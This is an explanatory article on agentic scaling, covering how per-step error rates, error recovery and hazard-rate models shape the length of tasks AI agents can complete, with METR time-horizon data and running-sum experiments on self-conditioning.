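# Agentic scaling: do capability gains compound or saturate when AI agents work on long tasks?

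## What agentic scaling means

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it acts through tools, receives the result and chooses its next action. Agentic scaling is the growth in what AI can do that comes from letting agents take more steps, use more compute (computer processing) or work in larger numbers on one task. The steps of such a task depend on one another, so a small change in how often a step goes wrong can greatly change the length of task an agent can finish. Whether these gains compound or saturate is an open question, partly because both words have several meanings and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

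### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. Everything else an agent does goes through the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the loop it runs in (some companies call it a harness). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools and some facts about the computer the agent is working on. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies with a final message.

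Suppose a shop's billing program gets some invoices wrong by a penny, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The model first requests a run of the tests, which compare the program's output with the right answers. One fails because the total should be 10.83 but the program returned 10.82. The model searches for the code that computes totals, reads that file, and finds that the program rounds each item before adding them up. It edits the file so that rounding comes last and runs the tests again. The invoice test now passes, but another fails because the code for refunds relied on the old rounding. The model reads and revises the refund code, runs the tests again, and, once they all pass, tells the user what it changed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to a competing coding agent, describes much the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests".

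The model itself doesn't change during this loop. At each step it works only from the text it is given, called its context, which grows with every tool call. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin acknowledges (reusing earlier computation keeps the amount of computation closer to linear). *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used on average about 3,500 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, as a single-round reasoning task about code. The cost came mainly from input, because the model reads the same material over and over.

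The context window is also a hard limit, and hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it. Codex and Claude Code both handle this by replacing the history with a summary, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. An agent deep in a long task is therefore working from a record that can contain its own mistakes and omit some of the user's instructions.

In a single-turn benchmark, by contrast, the model gives one answer to each question and takes no actions, so a wrong answer loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use "agentic" only for tasks that need sustained interaction with an environment, where the agent sees only part of the situation at first and has to change its plan as results come in. The billing bug qualifies because the failing test gave no hint about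 refunds. An early mistake in such a task can spoil everything after it, but the agent also has a chance to discover the mistake, which a single-turn benchmark doesn't offer.

A task with many steps is not necessarily long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could share the work. A typical long task, in METR's sense, is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

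### Where the phrase comes from

The best-known use of "agentic scaling" is by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who presented it in 2026 as a fourth scaling law. Strictly speaking, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how much something improves as some input grows. The original scaling laws described pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Models improved by a fairly predictable amount as they got larger and trained on more data. People in the industry later spoke of scaling in post-training (further training that makes the model useful) and at test time (letting the finished model generate more reasoning before it answers).

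Huang's keynote at Nvidia's GTC conference on 16 March 2026 included a video that described exponentially growing demand for compute and named the three older laws "and now Agentic systems" (NVIDIA, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin platform, details Groq integration* (2026) reported that the company was calling agentic scaling the industry's "fourth scaling law". Huang explained the idea more fully soon afterwards in an interview with Lex Fridman, who listed the four laws as Huang's (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Huang described an agent that does research, uses tools and, most importantly, starts sub-agents, until there is a large team. He said "It's kind of like multiplying AI" and compared it with Nvidia, which he finds much easier to scale by hiring employees than by scaling himself.

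This is an analogy rather than a fitted law, and Huang gives no formula, data or unit for the gain. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. On the day of the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) announced hardware for agents, including racks of processors for the environments agents work in and storage for their working memory, and Huang told the conference that he could see at least $1 trillion in demand through 2027. NVIDIA's developer blog promotes a processor with a similar argument, that each wave of AI created a new scaling law and agents now "scale actions". The claim might still be right, but NVIDIA sells the hardware that extra steps require, so its statements are weak evidence that those steps improve results.

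The phrase is in any case older than the keynote, and some researchers have put measurements under it. Kim and colleagues wrote of "agentic scaling" in December 2025, in connection with a statistical model fitted to 180 combinations of AI model, task and team structure. Their model accounts for about half of the variation in performance on data left out of the fit (R² = 0.513), and it gives little support to multiplication as a general rule. On financial analysis, which splits into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. (Teams and single agents had the same token budget. Huang has in mind spending more, so the result restricts his claim without refuting it.)

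*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, looks at a different quantity, the number of tokens one agent may use in sequence. The overall success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of this token limit, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of percentage points.

### What "compound" can mean

In the simplest sense, agentic scaling is how the length of task an agent can complete grows with its step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly. Suppose that steps fail independently and one failed step ruins the task. Then an agent with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138. The gain of half a percentage point doubles the length of the task but would hardly be visible on a single-turn benchmark. This calculation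 is only a starting point, because real agents can notice a bad step and repair it, as in the billing example.

Work can also build on itself within one run, and so can errors. An agent that writes a good test early on can use it at every later step. If the agent misdiagnoses a bug, the wrong diagnosis stays in its context, and it may write a lot of code based on it. In both cases the chance of error at one step depends on what happened earlier, which the simple arithmetic leaves out.

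The most ambitious meaning is that agents speed up the research that makes better agents. In Huang's interview, a version of this is that the experience agents gather becomes training data for the next model. Measurements are scarce. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if this large effect is real, gains would compound only if the speed-up itself grew as the agents improved, and one figure from one company is not enough to establish that. Most of what follows covers step accuracy and how individual runs unfold, and it discusses faster research only where someone has measured it.

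### Time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent runs.

Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR. A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the task. Someone who already knew the project would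 often need less time, so a two-hour horizon often represents less than two hours of work for an experienced employee.

### What "saturate" can mean

A benchmark saturates when it runs out of items that are hard for the best models. Its scores then stop rising even if models keep improving, and they become unreliable before that. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that as METR's own task collection saturated, the results depended more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that these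 capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones.

A separate kind of saturation occurs when a given model stops gaining from more steps or more compute. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. When the model wrote several independent solutions and any correct one counted, its success rate stayed near 80% as the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When it worked in a loop with feedback, its success rate rose from 58% to 93%. The plateau was therefore specific to independent attempts. At 20,000 tokens, the methods with feedback all reached about 98% or more, which left little room to measure further gains on these tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gain from larger token budgets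 varies sharply between benchmarks, and notes that a weak gain does not rule out larger ones with other tools or scaffolds.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the performance of one system of research agents from the number of sub-agents and how long they run. The formula's designers required it to level off at a perfect score as either number grows. It may predict well within the range they tested, but it can't be used to tell whether performance would level off below 100%.

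Progress between generations of models can also slow, but this is largely a separate matter because a new model may go well past the point where the old one levelled off. At its last update before November, METR had seen no evidence that growth in its time horizons was slowing. Newsroom America's account of the November update is more mixed. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and models do best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. They are weaker on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

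Even when time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

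### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models show what a given error rate would imply, whether or not real agents have it. Controlled experiments can identify causes because they lengthen a task and hold everything else fixed, but the tasks are usually rather artificial. Benchmark trends cover many models over several years but mix the effects of better models and better scaffolds. Repeated trials distinguish what an agent can do from what it does reliably, and experiments with added compute or checking measure how much these additions improve results. A case report of a very long run shows that something is possible but seldom includes how many similar attempts failed. Records from organisations that use agents are the best evidence of whether any of this leads to useful work, but they are also where the agent's contribution is hardest to separate from everyone else's.

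## Mathematical models of errors over many steps

The earlier example of a 69-step task used the simplest model of a long task, in which steps fail independently and one failed step ruins the whole. An agent with step accuracy p then finishes a chain of n steps with probability p^n. Turning the formula round gives the longest chain that the agent finishes at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

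where ln is the natural logarithm. If the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, and the length at a 50% success rate comes to about 0.69/e. So halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

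In this model, the chains of steps an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it can complete 50% of the time, whatever its accuracy per step.

### One formula, two conclusions

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue against language models, which write one token at a time. In slides from his seminar at New York University, described by PPC Land, he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun presents this as a fundamental limit on models that write this way.

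*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue almost the opposite. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% length, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. Small late gains in accuracy can therefore increase the 50% length more than large early gains, even though they look like stagnation on a benchmark of short questions.

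Both conclusions follow from the algebra. LeCun holds the error rate per step fixed and makes the output longer, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate for the whole task fixed and lower the error rate per step. Whether late gains in accuracy are worth more than early ones depends on the unit. A gain of one percentage point adds far more length when accuracy is already high, but each halving of the error rate doubles the length, whatever the starting point. The difficulty of the next halving is what matters, and the formula doesn't include it.

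Sinha and colleagues also calculate the step accuracy needed for length to keep doubling. For the 50% length to go from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, accuracy has to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%, which are gains of about 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. Exponential growth in length is therefore compatible with diminishing returns in accuracy, but diminishing returns don't necessarily produce it, since the gains could also shrink faster.

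Both sides use the same formula and assume that step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and a single error makes the whole task fail. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether those assumptions hold for systems that check their output as they go. If a model with recoverable errors fits such systems better, the argument is mathematically sound but doesn't apply to them.

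*Beyond Exponential Decay* questions the assumption that every token matters equally. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides the n tokens into k key ones, where errors are fairly likely, and a remainder where they are very rare:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

The important assumption is that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. Suppose that k is the square root of n, that each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that each other token has a one-in-a-million chance. A 10,000-token answer then has 100 key tokens and is correct 36% of the time. A 40,000-token answer has 200 key tokens and is correct 13% of the time. LeCun's formula, set to give the same 36% at 10,000 tokens, would give under 2% at 40,000.

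For agents, the number of consequential decisions therefore matters more than the number of steps. In the billing example, most steps were reading files and running tests, and only a few were choices that could have ruined the fix. It is unclear whether such choices become sparser as tasks get longer. A month-long project might contain as many per hour as an afternoon's work, in which case the success rate would again decay exponentially with task length.

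### Recovery

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm. The effective error rate is then e(1 − r), and the 50% length is about 0.69 / (e(1 − r)), so repair multiplies the length by 1/(1 − r). With a step accuracy of 99%, repairing half the errors raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 690. An agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none of its errors has the same 50% length, although it makes only a tenth as many errors per step.

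Here too, improvements matter more when the repair rate is already high. Raising the share of errors repaired from zero to 10% increases the length of task an agent can complete by 11%, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles that length.

Evidence on the size of r is mixed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from a substantial share of their errors. The median recovery took two steps on desktop computer tasks and three on web tasks, while the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 2,518 recorded runs, agents seldom noticed their errors, and many never recovered after the first one.

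A better model does not necessarily have a higher r. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, initially right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model tested, initially right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model was still far ahead. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would be wrong about 25% of the time after corrections and the stronger model about 5%. Perhaps the mistakes that a strong model still makes are the ones it is worst at detecting. But these models had only their own judgment to go on, and an agent often has outside evidence too, such as the failing test that exposed the refund problem in the billing example.

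A single share r also ignores how long an error stays in the work before the agent repairs it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, 3% of the surviving runs eventually fail at each step. A 10% chance of recovery at each contaminated step lowers this to about 0.9%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 0.26%.

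*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. The simple formula gives much the same answer if r is the chance that repair comes before failure. With a 50% chance of repair and a 5% chance of failure, r is about 91%, which multiplies the run length by 11. However, even with the 50% recovery rate, about 5% of surviving runs contain an unrepaired error at any given moment, and a run that stops then delivers faulty work.

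Repair can also do damage. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a language model that revises its answer again and again, seeing only the latest version. Call the probability that a right answer stays right c and the probability that a wrong one becomes right w. Accuracy after many rounds converges to

w / (1 − c + w)

and not to 100%, unless c is exactly 1. If each round fixes half of the wrong answers but spoils 1% of the right ones, accuracy stops at about 98%. A chain of steps checked in this way would have a 50% length of about 35 steps however many rounds of checking it got. If each round spoiled only 0.1% of right answers, the length would be about 350. After the first few rounds, the way to get further is to make the checking less destructive (or better at finding errors), and more checking of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

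### When progress compounds and when it levels off

The 50% length, 0.69/e, grows exponentially only if the error rate e falls by a constant factor in each period. If e halves every year, for example, the length doubles every year. If e instead falls by a constant number of percentage points each year, the length grows slowly at first and then increasingly fast as e approaches zero.

A floor on the error rate limits the 50% length. If the error rate in year t is a floor f plus a part that halves each year, the halving part eventually becomes negligible and the 50% length levels off near 0.69/f. The table compares two imaginary agents that both start with a 10% error rate, one with no floor and one with a floor of 0.1%.

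| Year | 50% length with no floor | 50% length with a 0.1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 55 | 51 |
| 5 | 221 | 169 |
| 7 | 887 | 390 |
| 10 | 7,097 | 632 |

After three years the two agents are almost indistinguishable, and even after five a noisy benchmark could easily miss the difference. By year ten they differ by a factor of more than eleven. A clean exponential trend is therefore good evidence that agents haven't reached a floor yet, but it does little to show that there isn't one.

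When agents can recover from errors, the length of task they can complete depends on the product e(1 − r), the error rate per step times the fraction of errors left unrepaired. If both factors halve in a year, that length quadruples. If the error rate stops falling but agents keep getting better at catching and repairing their errors, the length still grows. It levels off only when the product does, which can happen when agents cannot detect some of their errors. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions may write tests that all reflect the misreading.

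### Failure as a half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work, because running a command and redesigning a program could each count as one. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time and applied survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is then

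S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon.

This model is p^n with a continuous measure of length, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Dividing the task into pieces doesn't change the total risk, so six ten-minute pieces together carry the same risk as a single one-hour piece.

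The evidence for this came from METR's original 170 tasks. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. His curves had one adjustable number per agent, while METR's had two. He did not run a formal comparison and called the result suggestive. The model can also be checked against the ratio between horizons at different success rates. Under a constant hazard rate, the horizon at success rate a is ln(a)/ln(b) times the horizon at success rate b, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

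Ord also took the good fit as a hint that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because an agent that quickly repairs a fixed share of its errors also has a constant hazard rate, just a lower one. A careful agent that never corrects its errors and a careless one that corrects nearly all of them can therefore produce curves of the same shape.

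Another result in the essay holds even if the hazard rate isn't constant. If an agent's hazard rate falls by some factor at every point in a task, its horizons at all success rates grow by that factor, and the converse also holds. METR had found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days). From this, Ord inferred that new models were halving the hazard rate throughout the task about every seven months, which is the condition for compounding derived above, expressed in human time.

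### Hazard rates that decline

People didn't fit the pattern. In METR's data humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours if the hazard rate is constant. They were still above 20%. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data for both humans and AI agents with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^k)

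L sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the model reduces to the constant-hazard model. If k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, as with a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate declines. With k = 0.7, for example, it falls by about 19% each time the length of task completed doubles.

Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The Weibull curve's better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. Ord describes the estimates of k for AI as clustering around 0.6, with humans at about 0.37.

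Successive models differed mainly in L, while k hardly changed. This is reassuring on the question of compounding, because a larger L with a fixed k lengthens the horizons at all success rates by the same factor. The half-life interpretation was wrong in its details, but the steady proportional growth still held. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very good 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% one. A lower k would explain this, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models.

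A k below 1 can result from mixing easy and hard tasks, as well as from agents becoming less likely to fail once they have understood the problem. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 37% of five-hour tasks. Treated as a single survival curve, these results give a hazard of 28% in the first hour, 22% in the second and only 10% in the fifth. The hazard is constant within each group, but the combined hazard falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to the original essay.

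Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with k below 1. A mixture in which the hazard rate rises during each task can do the same if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The curve of success rate against task length therefore can't rule out that agents become more error-prone during a task, however much data is used to fit it.

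Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR runs each agent several times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that assumes the runs are independent predicted about 60%. Similarly, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and never on others.

Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard changes during a task. Two runs of a three-hour task cover the first three hours twice, while one run of a six-hour task covers them once and then continues for three more. If an agent succeeds in both three-hour runs more often than in one six-hour run, the later hours must be riskier than the first three. Zhao applied a statistical version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard in any of the main analyses. For most of the leading models,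 the estimates suggested a rising hazard, but in the newer release of the data this result disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

The test assumes that the opening of a six-hour task is as hard as a three-hour task. METR's data can't establish that, and Zhao found the corresponding assumption false in a controlled experiment on chains of arithmetic. It is therefore still unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. If it rises, breaking a job into short, checked pieces should help, but if it falls, restarting the agent loses the benefit of the lower risk.

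### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

These curves nearly agree in the middle but differ at the high success rates that much useful work requires. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. A Weibull curve raises these fractions to the power 1/k, which makes them smaller when k is below 1.

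METR uses a logistic curve, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of task length:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β) and the 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. In March 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model on this measure. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.6. The next table shows the other horizons under each curve when the 50% horizon is 12 hours.

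| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 2.4 hours | 1.7 minutes | 16% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | about 20 seconds | 30% |

The headline number is the same in every row, yet the longest task one could hand over with 99% confidence ranges from ten minutes to twenty seconds. A flatter curve is worse on short tasks and better on long ones, so it is not simply good or bad news. (The last column is pure extrapolation, since METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.)

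The choice of curve and the slope both contribute to the spread. If a logistic curve has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull curve with k = 0.7, its 99% horizon is 3.4 minutes, twice that of the Weibull curve. The gap can be much wider when each curve is fitted to the data separately. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's Weibull fit is a twentieth of that from the logistic fit. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, and regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain whichever curve is used.

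METR tested about a dozen ways of fitting the curve of success rate against task length by holding out each family of related tasks in turn and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well, so the comparison doesn't settle which curve is right. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

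Much of the distortion in the fitted curve comes from easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit flattens the whole curve. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Putting the two new horizons into the formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly 4 minutes instead of 20 seconds. Errors in the human times probably flatten the curve too, because some tasks that look short are really long.

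Occasional failures on trivial tasks may also mean that part of the risk doesn't depend on task length. One of METR's alternative fits multiplies every success probability by 0.995, so that one task in 200 fails regardless of length. This hardly affects the 50% horizon. But in the constant-hazard example it cuts the 99% horizon from 10 minutes to 5, and there is no 99.9% horizon, because even the shortest tasks succeed at most 99.5% of the time. This limit is separate from the floor on errors per step, and an agent could have it and still keep doubling its 50% horizon for years.

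More data of the same kind would not help much. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its method, estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, whereas its whole collection had about 230. This estimate matches a standard rule of thumb that it takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of a broken test or a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

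## Experiments that make the same task longer

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty as well as length, so METR's data can't show whether an agent becomes more error-prone as it works. An experimenter can separate the two by adding more steps of the same kind to one simple task, so that later steps are no harder than earlier ones. If the error rate still changes, the cause must be the length of the run or something the model wrote during it.

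### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it, so they designed a task that tests only execution. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "river". The model doesn't need to plan or recall any facts, because the words it receives determine each step and the dictionary contains all the numbers.

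The experiment tested two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion. Each turn contained one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, which means its average accuracy over those turns was at most about 95.5%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

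Larger models lasted for many more turns, although most of the smaller ones were already nearly perfect at a single step. The gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased, but Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. This is good experimental support for the compounding argument, because most of these models would have looked equal on a one-step test. It is less clear why size helps, since the task needs no extra knowledge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models contain redundant circuits that cancel out each other's errors, but a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

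### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the total it had last reported, so an early mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. That left two possible causes for the decline, the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of context length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

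Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate every model became, including the largest. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency helps a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

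The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before each answer. In this mode, which was developed through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to produce right answers instead of likely text. Dropping their earlier reasoning from the context may also help, because they then approach each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models never referred to their earlier answers.

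Thinking may help less in a software project than in the running sum, even if it makes the model less likely to imitate its own errors. In the running sum, the model can ignore its earlier answers and recompute the total, because all the words are still in the context. An agent doing real work can't always do this. In a software project, for example, it has to build on files that contain its earlier mistakes.

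Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic errors.

The evidence for self-conditioning in agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that self-conditioning might explain about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, but an agent could also do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

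Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *The Cost of Failure*. They interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through ALFWorld tasks, inserted one to three failed actions and the resulting error messages into its record, and let it continue with the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged. In a comparison group, they inserted harmless turns of the same length. The failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the harmless turns did. Extra text also lowered the success rate by itself, by nearly 6 points for three harmless turns, compared with 8 to 9 points for three failed actions.

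So the effect exists in an agent, but it is much smaller than the raw correlation suggests. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ordinary runs with no failed actions and in 6.7% of those where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record. Much of that gap probably arises because hard tasks produce both failed actions and failed runs. Task difficulty also confounds the figures for stronger models such as GPT-5.1, which succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without a failed action and 33.3% of runs with one. Wang, An and colleagues did the insertion experiment only on Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show how much of the gap failed actions cause in stronger models.

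### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words all at once and found the longest list that each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100. The last column below shows each result as an error rate, calculated with the simple model of independent errors.

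| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied steps per error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

GPT-5's implied step accuracy is 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length.

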